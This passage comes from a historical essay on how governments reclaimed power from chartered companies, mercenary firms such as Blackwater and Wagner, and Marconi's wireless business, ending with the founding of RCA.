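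The Royal Niger Company governed for thirteen years and paid its shareholders 6 per cent every year. This contradicts Phillips and Sharman's claim that the revived companies either folded within a few years or lingered as loss-making failures.

### The British South Africa Company learns to want less power

The British South Africa Company was a better example of a loss-making failure, at least while it governed. Cecil Rhodes had founded it to colonise what became Southern and Northern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe and Zambia. At the end of 1895 Leander Starr Jameson, its administrator there, led several hundred armed men into the Transvaal, an independent Boer republic, hoping to set off an uprising. The Boers captured them within days. Britain then put the company's police under an imperial officer. In 1898 it sent a resident commissioner to monitor Southern Rhodesia's administration and created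 a legislative council with some elected settlers. The company kept its charter, and by 1913 Jameson was its chairman.

The settlers threatened the company more than the supervision did. The directors had always assumed that the company owned all the unsold land, and they expected to make a fortune by selling it. The settlers' elected representatives said the company held this land only on behalf of the Crown. In January 1914 the Colonial Office referred the question to the Privy Council, which acted as the empire's highest court. While the case was pending, the government extended the company's charter for ten years. In July 1918 the Privy Council ruled that the company did not own the land but was entitled to compensation for the deficits it had run up in governing.

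The company claimed almost £8 million. In January 1921 a commission under Lord Cave awarded it £4,435,225, without interest and payable only once it had stopped governing. In 1918 the directors had still wanted to govern for as long as possible. After the ruling several of them wanted to stop governing, and Cave's terms made this urgent because each further year in power delayed the payment and added to the company's costs.

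The company negotiated with South Africa and Britain at the same time. South Africa agreed to pay £6,215,000 for the railway rights and unsold land if Southern Rhodesia joined it. In October 1922 the colony's voters, nearly all of them white, chose self-government instead. Britain then offered £3,750,000 in place of the Cave award, a smaller sum but available immediately. It also offered to recognise the company as owner of all the mineral rights in Northern Rhodesia, having already promised special protection for those in Southern Rhodesia. The company received the money on 1 October 1923, the day Southern Rhodesia became self-governing, and Britain took over Northern Rhodesia the following April.

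The mineral rights were worth far more than the directors seem to have expected. The company declared its first dividend in June 1924, its share price doubled within a year, and royalties from Northern Rhodesia's copper mines later made it very profitable for decades. Its title to such assets was often doubtful. African Economic History Network's *Regulatory Capture in the British Empire* argues that the British government favoured the company's ownership claims while acknowledging they had no legal basis. The company traced its rights to concessions from African rulers, but Africans had almost no say in the settlement.

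Phillips and Sharman's argument about cost explains why the directors wanted to leave, but not why Britain gave power in Southern Rhodesia to the settlers instead of governing directly.

| Company | What prompted the change | Legal instrument | Price | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch East India Company | Near-bankruptcy and a revolution at home | State committee replaced the directors, 1796; charter lapsed, 1799 | The company's debts | Nothing |
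| Hudson's Bay Company | Fear of US expansion; Canada's demand for land | Deed of surrender, 1869, in force 1870 | £300,000, from Canada | Trading posts, up to a twentieth of the fertile belt, its trade |
| Royal Niger Company | Rivalry with France | Revocation of the charter, 1899 | £865,000 | Trading stations and half of some mineral royalties for 99 years |
| British South Africa Company | Settler opposition, the loss of its land claim, mounting deficits | Agreement with the Crown, 1923 | £3,750,000 | Mineral rights, railway interests |

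## Why did Russia absorb Wagner while the United States only regulated Blackwater?

Besides trading companies, governments tolerated mercenaries and privateers until about 1900, according to Laboratorium's *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005), a review of the political scientist Janice Thomson's book *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns*. Thomson argues that rulers liked private violence because they could share the profits when it succeeded and disown it when it failed. Eventually other governments began to hold a state responsible for what its subjects did abroad, whether or not it controlled them, which gave states good reason to ban private violence or take charge of it.

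Privateers are her clearest example. A privateer was a private ship with a government licence to capture enemy merchant vessels and keep much of the proceeds. Privateers cost the treasury almost nothing, but their captains also seized neutral cargoes, which drew their governments into disputes, and some crews turned to piracy when their licences ended with the war. In April 1856, after the Crimean War, seven powers signed the Declaration of Paris, which abolished privateering.

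Blame was probably only part of the reason governments gave up private force. This was also easier when they had something to replace it with. Britain had the most to lose from privateers because it had the world's largest merchant fleet, and its navy was strong enough to do without them. The United States refused to sign the 1856 Declaration of Paris, which banned privateering, because its navy was small and it expected to need privateers in a war against a stronger naval power.

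### Executive Outcomes and a law few companies obeyed

Eeben Barlow founded the private military company Executive Outcomes in South Africa in 1989 and recruited many veterans of the apartheid-era army. In the early 1990s the company trained Angola's army and fought the UNITA rebels, whom many of its men had helped a few years earlier. It later fought rebels in Sierra Leone at the Sierra Leonean government's request. South Africa's new government did not hire the company. The government distrusted a company full of former apartheid special forces and worried about the effect on its foreign policy, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the use of mercenaries* (2011).

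South Africa responded with the Regulation of Foreign Military Assistance Act of 1998, which banned mercenary activity, defined as "direct participation as a combatant in armed conflict for private gain". The Act required permission for other military services in foreign conflicts, including advice, training, recruitment, logistics, medical care and armed protection. A company needed one approval to offer its services and another for the actual agreement. The defence minister made each decision after a recommendation from a cabinet committee that mainly handled arms exports. Executive Outcomes dissolved on 31 December 1998.

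Few companies seem to have applied. The committee told Parliament that it had considered two applications in 2003–04 and refused both. In 2009 its chairman said the committee had not yet dealt with the Act. By late 2010 prosecutors had brought eight cases and won six, all against individuals. Mark Thatcher, a son of the former British prime minister, pleaded guilty and was fined 3 million rand for his part in financing a failed coup in Equatorial Guinea. Richard Rouget, who had recruited former soldiers to fight in Côte d'Ivoire, was fined 100,000 rand, later reduced to 75,000.

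The Act applied only where there was an "armed conflict", a term it defined poorly. An estimated 2,000 to 4,000 South Africans were working in Iraq, but prosecutors struggled to find expert witnesses who would say that the country was in an armed conflict. The UN Human Rights Council's working group heard that much of the industry had moved abroad or gone underground.

South Africa's parliament passed a stricter law in 2006, but it takes effect only when the president proclaims it, and some 17 years later no president had done so. *Regulating foreign military involvement*, published by ICoCA, an association that oversees a code of conduct for security companies, also describes a South African company that fought insurgents in Mozambique from 2020, reportedly without permission, and faced no charges.

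South Africa still uses the old Act against individuals. In November 2026, according to SAnews' *Foreign national to appear in court for alleged attempt to join Russia-Ukraine war* (2026), police arrested a man at Johannesburg's main airport, allegedly on his way to fight, and charged him under it. South Africa had got rid of the company that embarrassed it, but it had not gained control of the soldiers' skills, which they could sell from almost anywhere.

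### Which court could try Blackwater's guards?

The State Department hired the American company Blackwater to protect US diplomats in Iraq. On 16 September 2007, Blackwater guards blocked traffic at Nisour Square in Baghdad to clear a route for an official, and then opened fire. *How the Blackwater pardons could have a lasting impact* (Rogin, 2020) reports 17 civilians dead and 24 wounded. The guards said they had come under attack, but the FBI found that 14 of the killings broke the rules on deadly force.

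It was unclear which court could try Blackwater's guards. The US occupation authority had exempted contractors from Iraqi law for anything they did under their contracts. The US Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act (MEJA) let civilian courts try Defense Department contractors for serious crimes abroad. Congress had extended it in 2004 to other agencies' contractors, but only if their work supported the Defense Department's mission, so it might not cover Blackwater's guards, who were protecting diplomats. Congress had also allowed courts-martial for civilians accompanying the armed forces in operations like the one in Iraq. But the Supreme Court had been hostile to military trials of civilians since 1957, as the Congressional Research Service's *Private Security Contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan* explains.

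After the shooting, Congress tightened the supervision of contracts. A January 2008 law required the Defense Department to write rules on how companies selected, trained and equipped armed guards in combat zones (PolicyRisk reproduces the text). Under the same law, the Defense Department, the State Department and the US aid agency had to agree on who would investigate suspected crimes. Later that year, Congress required contractors to report alleged offences by their staff.

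Iraq responded more bluntly, revoking Blackwater's licence and negotiating an end to contractors' immunity from Iraqi law from January 2009. A year later, the Congressional Research Service still thought that some contractors might be outside the jurisdiction of every US court.

In 2008 the United States and sixteen other countries also signed the Montreux Document, a non-binding statement of how existing international law applies to private military companies. The signatories included Iraq, South Africa, and Angola and Sierra Leone, where Executive Outcomes had fought, but not Russia. Under the document, a state that hires a company keeps its own duties under the laws of war, and is responsible for the company's conduct if it directed that conduct or gave the company governmental authority. The document recommends that states decide which tasks they will never contract out, vet the companies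 they use, and make sure their courts can try crimes committed abroad. It allows states to keep using private force if they supervise it, whereas the states Thomson describes abolished the private violence that others blamed them for.

The criminal case took more than a decade. In December 2008 prosecutors charged five guards with manslaughter, and a sixth pleaded guilty. A judge threw out the charges a year later because the prosecution had relied on statements the guards gave State Department investigators under threat of losing their jobs. An appeals court revived the case, and in 2014 a jury convicted four of the men. By 2019 one was serving life for murder, and the other three had sentences of twelve to fifteen years. President Donald Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

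In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected the argument that MEJA never covered State Department guards and that the Justice Department had to invent a link to the military. Defense.info's *Blackwater Pardons were the Right Call* makes the same argument. JURIST's *Trump's Blackwater Pardons Reveal Security Contractor Impunity Tendencies Typical for Republicans* (2020), an opinion piece opposing the pardons, blames contractors' impunity on a lack of political will and says that the Justice Department at one point had a single person working on such cases. The convictions showed that prosecutors could use the law against a State Department contractor if they persisted long enough, but the pardons gave other guards less reason to fear it.

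Blackwater survived as a private business, and the government did not take over its guards. The company lost its best-known contract in 2009, when the State Department gave its Baghdad work to a rival, Triple Canopy. Blackwater changed its name to Xe Services that year and became Academi after its founder, Erik Prince, sold it to private investors, as AlterNet's *Attorney for Blackwater murder victim* (2020) recounts.

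### Wagner's money, shells and prisoners

Wagner relied on the Russian state far more than Blackwater relied on Washington. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman who had grown rich on state catering contracts, built it up from 2014. In June 2023 Putin acknowledged that the state had paid Wagner about 86 billion roubles, roughly a billion dollars, over the previous year. The defence ministry also controlled Wagner's ammunition, and Prigozhin publicly accused it of withholding shells from his men. He recruited in Russia's prisons, and in early 2023 US officials estimated that 40,000 of Wagner's 50,000 fighters in Ukraine were convicts. By then the ministry was taking over prison recruitment.

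Wagner's African operation was smaller and more professional. *Putin's New Frontier* (Notte 2025) estimates that it had 3,500 to 4,500 men, under experienced field commanders, about a year into the full-scale war. The force protected governments, fought rebels and had its own commercial interests.

The defence ministry moved against Wagner just after the company had finished its main job in Ukraine. In May 2023 Wagner captured Bakhmut and began to withdraw. On 10 June the ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, and Putin soon backed the order. Prigozhin refused the contracts, which would have put his fighters under the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, whom he had been insulting for months.

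On 24 June Wagner's men occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow, shooting down several Russian aircraft on the way. Prigozhin called off the advance the same day, after the president of Belarus brokered a deal that let Prigozhin and his men move there.

The state ordered Wagner to come under its control two weeks before the mutiny, so the mutiny cannot have prompted that decision and was at least partly a reaction to it. Wagner depended on the ministry for money and shells, which would have ruined it eventually but did not prevent a revolt by men who already had tanks, and the order left Prigozhin three weeks in which he could still use them.

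After the mutiny, the state took Wagner's weapons first. In July the defence ministry said it had collected more than 2,000 pieces of equipment and 2,500 tonnes of ammunition. The men were harder to bring under state control, as the East India Company's European troops had been. Putin met Wagner fighters on 29 June and offered them a new structure under Wagner's chief of staff, Andrei Troshev, but Notte says Troshev failed to bring them over.

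Prigozhin visited his African customers to try to keep them. On 22 August a deputy defence minister, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, and a general from military intelligence told Khalifa Haftar, the commander who controls eastern Libya, that the ministry would now run Russia's operations there. Prigozhin died in a plane crash in Russia the next day. Western officials suspected assassination, and the Kremlin denied involvement.

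### How much Russia really absorbed

The ministry replaced Wagner in Africa with Africa Corps, a force under Yevkurov and military intelligence. In Ukraine, former Wagner fighters went to several bodies, including the National Guard, Chechen units and Redut, another nominally private company with close links to the ministry. The table shows what became of Wagner's presence outside Russia and Ukraine, with several dates taken from a British intelligence assessment published by Kyiv Post (2025).

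| Country | What happened to Wagner |
|---|---|
| Syria | The ministry told fighters to sign contracts or leave, and replaced Wagner by late 2023 |
| Libya | The ministry took over by early 2024 |
| Mali | Wagner and Africa Corps overlapped until Wagner announced its departure in June 2025 |
| Central African Republic | Still operating as Wagner in November 2026, with around 2,000 men by the 2025 estimate |
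| Belarus | Around 300 men still independent in July 2025 |

Russia could not absorb most of the large army Wagner had in 2022. Prigozhin said that about 20,000 of his men had died at Bakhmut, and many surviving convicts had earned pardons and gone home. Notte cites a report that the planners of Africa Corps first hoped for 40,000 troops, cut the target to 20,000 and missed that too. In May 2024 Britain's defence ministry thought Africa Corps had a little over 2,000.

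Russia mostly left the parts of Wagner it absorbed in Africa as they were. Notte finds no sign of genuinely new units and calls the change largely a rebranding. The analysts John Lechner and Sergey Eledinov report in Responsible Statecraft that whole Wagner units kept their structure, staff and logistics inside Africa Corps. However, their commanders lost much of their freedom and had to get decisions approved at several levels. Some men in Mali refused to come under the Defense Ministry and were expected to return to Russia, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Wagner Withdrawal Signals Potential Change in Russian Approach to Mali*.

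The handover weakened Russia's military effort in Mali. In July 2024 separatists ambushed a Russian column at Tinzaouaten, in the north, in one of the deadliest attacks on Russian forces in Africa for years. Lechner blames the divided command, in which Africa Corps gave the orders while Wagner's leaders remained in the field. Since then Africa Corps has preferred training and guarding to fighting. One expert based in Mali's capital, Bamako, complained to Notte's workshop that "Mali needs people to fight for them, not just training". By 2026 jihadists were blocking fuel deliveries to Bamako, and an offensive had killed Mali's defence minister. allAfrica's *What Russia's Africa Corps Is Actually Doing in Mali* (2026) reports that Africa Corps was escorting tanker convoys into the city.

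This looks like the trade-off between competence and control that governor's dilemma theory predicts, but the evidence is mixed. Wagner had not been winning in Mali either, and its competence involved much brutality. ADF Magazine reports that Wagner and Malian soldiers caused more than 1,440 civilian casualties between January 2024 and June 2025, four times as many as the main jihadist group. A more cautious Russian force may have been better for Malian civilians than for their government.

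The ministry has not got its way in the Central African Republic, where Wagner's fighters never signed the new contracts. In 2025 Moscow pressed President Faustin-Archange Touadéra to switch to Africa Corps and to pay in cash, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia demands Central African Republic replace Wagner with Africa Corps* (2025). ACLED, which monitors conflicts, judged in *What does the Wagner Group's exit from Mali mean for Russian activity* (2025) that Wagner could not last without Prigozhin and the Kremlin's patronage.

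It had continued for more than another year when Africa Intelligence's *Wagner and Africa Corps figure out how to work together* (2026) reported a compromise in September 2026. Wagner would keep its security and business contracts, and Africa Corps would reduce its presence in the capital, Bangui. By November, Wagner's interests there ranged from gold and diamonds to cheap beer and sachets of coconut-flavoured vodka, according to an Agence France-Presse report published by Seneweb, *En Centrafrique, le groupe Wagner investit "les moindres espaces possibles"* (2026).

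### Was Wagner ever a private company?

Some would say that Russia had nothing to reclaim because Wagner was always an arm of the state. Russian law does not recognise private military companies, and Putin said in July 2023 that Wagner did not exist in law. The state paid Wagner's men, supplied its shells and let it recruit from prisons. The defence ministry negotiated the terms on which Wagner first went to Mali. Experts at Notte's workshop doubted that Prigozhin's African businesses had been especially profitable, which makes it harder to believe that Wagner could have funded itself. On this view, Putin reorganised a deniable branch of his own forces, which makes Blackwater the wrong comparison.

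The objection is more convincing about money than about control. The mutiny doesn't show that Wagner was outside state control, since regular soldiers mutiny too. But to take over Wagner, the ministry had to visit foreign governments to ask for it and offer its soldiers the choice of leaving, neither of which is normally necessary when a general takes over another general's division. Three years after Prigozhin's death, a group of Wagner men still had their own contracts with a foreign president, despite the ministry's efforts to replace them. The Sentry, an investigative group quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Russia boosts Mali military support as Africa Corps replaces Wagner* (2026), calls the arrangement "semi-private", which seems about right.

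Wagner's odd status also made it easier to absorb. The Defense Ministry already supplied much of what it used, and Prigozhin had little hope of winning compensation in court. If the US government had wanted Blackwater, it would have had to buy the company from Prince or defend a seizure in court.

### Why the two governments acted differently

Wagner threatened the Russian government itself, while Blackwater seriously damaged an American policy. The Nisour Square killings helped turn Iraqi leaders against immunity for US troops, which hastened the American withdrawal in 2011, but nobody in Washington had to fear Blackwater's guards. In a 2023 assessment published by Kyiv Post, British intelligence said Wagner had gone from the defence ministry's trusted auxiliary to one of the main threats to the regime. Better training rules and a clearer criminal law would not have reassured Putin just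 after an armed column had approached Moscow. The danger explains why Russia acted so quickly and forcefully after June 2023, though not why it had earlier ordered the signing of contracts.

Spare capacity made it easier for Russia to absorb Wagner. Russia had a large army with its own commanders and military intelligence service, and by June 2023 it no longer needed Wagner at Bakhmut. The United States had no comparable reserve of guards. In March 2010 it was using more than 27,000 armed private security contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan, and many officials and analysts believed the Pentagon could not carry out its mission without them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Defense's Use of Private Security Contractors* (2010). Eurasia Review's *Private Security Companies Working For The U.S. Government* reports that officials said the same of the State Department,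 and adds that hiring guards as needed can cost less than keeping a permanent force.

The United States did not depend much on Blackwater in particular. It could give the Baghdad contract to Triple Canopy without creating a government guard service. Because the work was easy to move between companies, the government could punish one supplier and keep using the industry. South Africa, by contrast, had no use for Executive Outcomes' services, so it had no reason to absorb the company and no contract to withhold from it.

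A company's other customers affect how far its government can push it. Blackwater earned most of its money from the US government, so new contract terms mattered to it. Executive Outcomes earned its money abroad, and after 1998 others in its business could leave South Africa and carry on. Wagner's experience varied by customer. Mali's government said within weeks of Wagner's mutiny that it dealt only with the Russian state, and Russia's defense ministry eventually took over there. In the Central African Republic, Wagner's men had helped guard the president and built businesses that did not depend on the ministry's budget. When Wagner announced that it was leaving Mali, its commander in Bangui told Lechner, "We have leverage and arguments to stay here."

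## How did governments take control of early wireless?

Guglielmo Marconi's wireless company got its leverage from patents, coastal stations and a rule against exchanging messages with anyone who used a competitor's equipment, not from soldiers as Wagner did. Governments spent about twenty years taking that leverage away.

Before wireless, navies sent messages by flag, searchlight and pigeon. In 1899 Royal Navy ships using Marconi's sets communicated over up to 74 nautical miles, according to the Naval Submarine League. The next year the Royal Navy bought his equipment for many of its ships (Maritime Archaeology Trust, 2021). Commanders could now give new orders to ships far out of sight.

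### Marconi's rule against rival equipment

Marconi's company preferred to lease its sets and supply its own operators. Its standard contract forbade these operators to communicate with ships or stations that used other makers' equipment, so a shipowner who chose a competitor's set could get no answer from much of the coast. The company said that all other systems infringed its patents, and that competitors should not benefit from stations it had built at great expense. The fullest account of the American side is the US Navy's official history, Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963), which naturally favours the Navy. Howeth thinks the company hoped to win a worldwide monopoly without the cost and risk of patent suits.

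In December 1899 Marconi's subsidiary, American Marconi, told the US Navy that it would lease equipment but not sell it. The Navy refused the offer at once, waited two years for something better, and in 1903 installed German sets in many of its major ships and shore stations.

Early in 1902, Prince Heinrich of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, tried to send President Theodore Roosevelt a telegram of thanks from a liner with German wireless equipment. The Marconi operators at Nantucket, Massachusetts, refused it. Germany called a conference in Berlin in August 1903, and another in 1906 produced a treaty requiring coast stations to communicate with all ships, whatever system they carried. The treaty took effect in July 1908. The US Senate shelved it and reconsidered only after the United States lost its invitation to the next conference. At that conference, in London in 1912, the Marconi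 company announced that it had given up its policy of refusing to communicate with ships that used other systems.

Governments paid no compensation for this. The company kept its stations and patents, but could no longer win customers by ignoring everyone else's.

### What Britain paid in 1909, and in 1870

Marconi's company had built a dozen British coast stations before the law required a licence. The Wireless Telegraphy Act of 1904 made it illegal to install or operate wireless equipment without a licence from the Postmaster General, according to the archive guide AIM25. In August 1904 the Post Office signed an agreement giving the company rights to licences for its coast stations, so the government would have to buy those rights back if it wanted the stations.

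The British Post Office bought wireless stations from the Marconi company in September 1909 for £15,000. The Spectator (1909) lists six Marconi stations and a seventh, at North Foreland, that the company had managed jointly with Lloyd's, the insurance market. According to Hansard (1909), the price covered land, buildings and equipment, the surrender of the licence rights, and fourteen years' free use of the company's present and future patents, mainly for communicating with ships and islands. The Postmaster General, Sydney Buxton, said that government ownership was desirable for commercial and strategic reasons, that the Admiralty agreed, and that he wanted to prevent a private monopoly. He also promised jobs to the company's discharged operators if they were of good character, so that the Post Office could keep their skills.

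The company kept its long-distance stations at Poldhu and Clifden, which communicated with America. An MP asked whether the government could take them over in a war. Buxton replied, "I think that is so," and asked for notice of the question.

The purchase looks like a good bargain. According to Hansard, the Post Office had built its own station at Bolt Head for about £2,000. Seven similar stations would have cost about £14,000, so the patents and licence rights came almost free. By 1909 the company was in a weak bargaining position because the treaty had opened its stations to every ship, the government controlled new licences, and other inventors were offering their own systems.

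The Post Office had been a much less careful buyer when it took over the inland telegraphs in 1870. The price of twenty years' net profits looked high, because the largest company's shares had never sold for more than fourteen years' dividends. That comparison comes from *The British State Telegraphs* (1907) by the economist Hugo Meyer, an opponent of state ownership. The table compares the government's forecast, from Hansard, with Meyer's figures for the outcome, converted at his rate of five dollars to the pound.

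| Item | Forecast in 1869 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to telegraph companies | £5.7 million | £5.8 million |
| Payments to railway companies | £700,000 | £2 million to £2.2 million |
| Rearranging and extending the lines | £300,000 | £1.7 million |
| Running costs as a share of revenue | 53 per cent | Over 92 per cent on average |

In June 1868 the government had told Parliament that the purchase and the extensions together would cost only £3 million to £4 million. Its worst mistake was agreeing a price with the telegraph companies before it understood the railways' rights. Most telegraph wires ran along railway land on leases with an average of 24 years left. When the leases ended, the railways could have removed the wires and started their own telegraph businesses, so the government had to pay them for giving up that opportunity.

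The bargaining got worse because an election was due and both parties had committed themselves to the purchase. The government therefore satisfied its opponents one by one, until only a couple of MPs on the select committee were seriously questioning the figures. One firm, Bonelli's, had been collapsing for years. Its secretary told the committee it would accept £5,000, but the company disowned the offer and eventually got £22,500, as Hansard records.

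The price was less absurd than it looks. The companies' profits were growing by at least 10 per cent a year, and the Post Office also acquired a trained staff and a legal monopoly that later proved to cover telephones and wireless. Meyer says that rising wages, price cuts and wasteful management, not the purchase price, caused the later losses. This explanation supported his case against state ownership better than a single bad bargain would have.

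### The US Navy takes over the stations

The United States relied on emergency powers. The Radio Act of 1912 introduced licences and let the president close a station, remove its equipment or let the government use it "in time of war or public peril or disaster". The owner had to be paid just compensation. By then American Marconi had absorbed its main competitor, which had gone bankrupt, and dominated the business.

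When war began in Europe in August 1914, the United States remained neutral. President Woodrow Wilson forbade wireless stations to send or receive unneutral messages and told the Navy to enforce the order, as QST's *Wireless Censorship* (1917) explains. In a letter printed by The Wireless Age (1914), American Marconi replied that the Commerce Department had jurisdiction. The company challenged the Navy in court and lost. United States Early Radio History reports that the station in dispute reopened in January 1915, after the company agreed to follow the Navy's rules.

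Two stations under German control, Tuckerton in New Jersey and Sayville on Long Island, were a more delicate problem. Wireless had become an important link between the United States and Germany because the war had severed the cables. The Navy first censored the stations' messages and then replaced their staff with its own, according to the magazine Radio Broadcast. It took over Tuckerton in September 1914 and Sayville in July 1915. The government did not seize the stations from their owners until it entered the war in 1917, so it controlled Tuckerton for more than two years, and Sayville for nearly two, without owning either.

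Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the navy, wanted the government to own the whole system permanently. In December 1916 he asked Congress to have the government buy every commercial station within two years. He argued that the fleet needed a complete coastal system, and that private and naval stations were increasingly drowning out each other's signals. Representative Joshua Alexander's bill, then before Congress, would also have limited foreign shareholdings. Edward Nally, American Marconi's general manager, attacked much of the bill but avoided that clause because he did not want to reveal how much of his company foreigners owned.

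The war gave Daniels temporary control before Congress had decided. On 7 April 1917, the day after the United States declared war on Germany, the Navy took over the country's wireless stations. Wilson ordered it to remove the equipment from stations it did not need, as CIMSEC notes. Until 1 March 1920, the Navy handled all American radio traffic, including commercial messages, except for the Army's field communications.

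Daniels then started buying wireless stations and equipment. In May 1918 the Navy paid $1.6 million for the Federal Telegraph Company's stations and patents. The company's representatives had said that Marconi was trying to acquire them, but Howeth calls this report unconfirmed and adds that the representatives were anxious to sell, so the Navy may have had no rival bidder. The Navy also persuaded the US Shipping Board to buy the wireless sets on American seagoing ships.

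In Howeth's account, Daniels believed that possession was nine-tenths of the law. The Navy's largest purchase by number of stations became public on 4 December 1918, more than three weeks after the armistice. The Evening Post's *Marconi Wireless* (1918) reported that the Navy had bought all of American Marconi's stations except four high-power ones for long-distance messages. The Federal and Marconi purchases raised the number of naval stations from 58 to 111, according to the New York Herald (1918).

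### How the government got round the patents

The Navy owned stations, but it still needed patent rights to build modern equipment for them. The most important new component was the three-element vacuum tube, which amplified weak signals. In September 1916 a court found that the inventor Lee de Forest had infringed Marconi's patent on an earlier tube, and that Marconi had infringed de Forest's patent on the new one. After that, nobody could legally make the three-element tube unless both sides agreed.

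The Navy ordered tubes and other equipment despite disputes over the patents. Manufacturers believed a 1910 law protected them from infringement suits because it let patent owners claim compensation from the government, and the lower courts agreed. But on 4 March 1918 the Supreme Court ruled that the manufacturers were liable, and they threatened to stop production. Franklin D. Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the navy, wrote to the De Forest company on 29 March accepting responsibility on the government's behalf. In July Congress confirmed the arrangement by allowing patent owners to sue only the government. This in effect pooled the patents for war work, since a factory could use any of them and the government would pay any compensation owed.

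The cost to the government was fairly modest. After the war a government board examined 1,400 contracts, covering equipment that had cost $40.4 million. Seven firms claimed a total of $14.9 million, and others named no figure. The board recommended awards totaling just under $2.9 million, including $1.25 million for American Marconi. Congress declined to fund the awards and left the claims to the courts, which eventually settled nearly all of them.

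### Did naval control speed up wireless?

Howeth argues that the Navy rescued American radio. By 1914, he writes, private research had almost stopped. American Marconi depended on its British parent, and another leading firm had dismissed its chief inventor and was short of money. The Navy designed its own receivers, paid for more powerful transmitters and made transatlantic service reliable. Many early household radios copied naval designs. FoundSF's *Navy Contracts and Expansion at Federal During World War I* describes how the Navy, as the largest American customer, had long pushed manufacturers forward by setting specifications beyond what they could yet build.

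Vacuum-tube equipment was almost unknown in 1914 and was becoming standard by 1918, according to Marconi Heritage's *Orders to the Fleet*, which attributes the acceleration to wartime needs and purchasing. Neither required the Navy to own or run every station. Freedom from patent suits probably mattered as much, and Congress could have granted that while leaving the stations in private hands. A private company, General Electric, had spent more than $1 million developing the Alexanderson alternator, the best long-distance transmitter of the period.

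Naval control also had drawbacks that the Navy's official history mentions only in passing. Private operators lost nearly three years of business, and some lost their equipment. Much of the equipment the government bought was still in its crates when the board valued it. The Navy had equipped all its surface ships with wireless by the middle of 1907, but Howeth admits that the fleet was slow to use the sets.

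The system served more than the Navy. It carried commercial traffic, broadcast messages to merchant ships so that they did not have to reveal their positions by replying, and did more for the armies in Europe than for the fleet. The Navy's money and its protection from patent suits almost certainly sped up the development of equipment, but there is much less reason to think that its monopoly of the stations did.

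### Why Congress refused a permanent monopoly

Daniels returned to Congress on 12 December 1918, a month after the armistice. He described the wartime system, congratulated the Navy on buying the stations, and asked for a law to make its control permanent. Without such a law, American Marconi could build new stations as soon as the wartime powers ended.

The purchases counted against him with the committee, which had earlier refused to approve a bill to buy wireless equipment. Representative Edmonds of Pennsylvania told him that he had taken over the commercial systems "without the consent of Congress". Outside Congress, American Marconi led the opposition, as it had before the war. Its allies among the engineers argued that the government would be regulating its own competitors and that inventors would have nobody to sell to. Many amateur operators had also objected, until the Navy amended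 the bill to placate them.

On 16 January 1919 the committee unanimously set the bill aside, and Congress never took it up again. Howeth emphasises the elections of November 1918, which gave the Republicans, who favoured private industry, control of both houses. But the new Congress had not yet taken office, so Democrats on the committee must have voted against their own administration's bill. At the time, the government also controlled the railways, telephones and telegraphs. In July 1919 Wilson approved the return of the wireless stations to their owners on 1 March 1920.

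### Keeping the alternator from Marconi

By early 1919, most naval officers had given up on public ownership and wanted a strong private company under American control. Their opportunity came when British Marconi offered General Electric just over $3 million for 24 Alexanderson transmitters, and then another $1 million towards development costs, in return for exclusive use. The deal would have given a British company the best long-distance equipment in the world when Britain already dominated undersea cables.

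Rear Admiral Bullard, the Navy's director of communications, and Commander S. C. Hooper met General Electric's directors in New York on 7 and 8 April. They had no legal power to stop the sale, so they appealed to the directors' patriotism. Bullard also told Owen Young, one of the directors, in confidence that President Wilson wanted American control of radio. No written instruction from Wilson survives. His doctor later testified that Wilson had wanted to send Young such a message, but by then both Wilson and Bullard were dead.

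The directors broke off the talks with Marconi, which left General Electric with an expensive invention and no customer. The naval officers suggested that it start its own communications company. A draft agreement of May 1919 committed the Navy to urging Congress to grant the new company a monopoly of long-distance radio. In return, a senior naval officer would attend board meetings, and the company and the government would share patents. Daniels still preferred public ownership, and the agreement appeared to create a monopoly, so he refused to sign it without consulting Congress, but General Electric went ahead without him.

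General Electric needed American Marconi's stations and staff, but the company's British parent was reluctant to sell its shares. The Navy still held the high-power stations, however, and although Congress had not banned foreign control of wireless on American soil, the directors in London believed it might. That possibility persuaded them to sell, and on 5 September 1919, after two months of talks, General Electric bought 364,826 of their shares in American Marconi.

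General Electric founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on 17 October, and a month later RCA took over American Marconi's business. Three of its founding articles dealt with the government's concerns:

- Directors and officers had to be US citizens.
- Foreigners could hold and vote no more than 20 per cent of the shares.
- The government could take part in running the company as far as the directors thought advisable.

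RCA's board invited Wilson to nominate a naval officer to present the government's views at its meetings. Wilson approved Bullard, who attended 29 of the 32 meetings. American Marconi's employees noticed little except a new name on their pay cheques. Nally became RCA's president.

### What control the Navy had over RCA

The US government achieved its main aim without buying any shares. The British company that had dominated American commercial wireless in 1917 had no controlling stake in any major American operator by 1920. The government returned the stations it had requisitioned but kept the coastal stations it had bought, and used them to carry private messages where no commercial service was available.

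The Navy had much less influence over how RCA behaved. In January 1920 it urged General Electric and the telephone company AT&T to share their tube patents, so that every ship could buy tubes. They did so in July, and RCA became the only seller. RCA then refused to supply competing operators, or shipowners who did not lease or buy its equipment or use its maintenance service. Hooper complained to Young in January 1921 that Marconi's old methods had returned, and Howeth notes that many of Marconi's old managers were now at RCA. The restrictions lasted until April 1922, and even then RCA attached conditions. It did not license its patents to other reputable manufacturers on fair terms until 1927, after public anger had led Congress to order an investigation of the industry.

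Bullard had a place at RCA's board meetings, but the Navy had no written promises to enforce because Daniels had turned down the draft agreement. That agreement might have obliged RCA to share patents with the government, which RCA later refused to do. Daniels's worry about monopoly was justified, but rejecting the agreement did not prevent one.

The Navy then tried supporting a competitor, the Federal Telegraph Company. It returned the patents it had bought from Federal in 1918, which Federal needed for a contract to build stations in China. Young objected that competing American stations would benefit only foreigners. He also told the secretary of the navy in December 1921 that he knew of no department with clear authority over radio. The secretary answered that the Navy had held that responsibility since 1904, and that RCA would take the consequences if it ignored naval advice. Nine months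 later Federal was short of money, and it formed a joint venture with RCA to build the Chinese stations, with RCA owning 70 per cent.

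## Why did some governments keep the railways and others return them?

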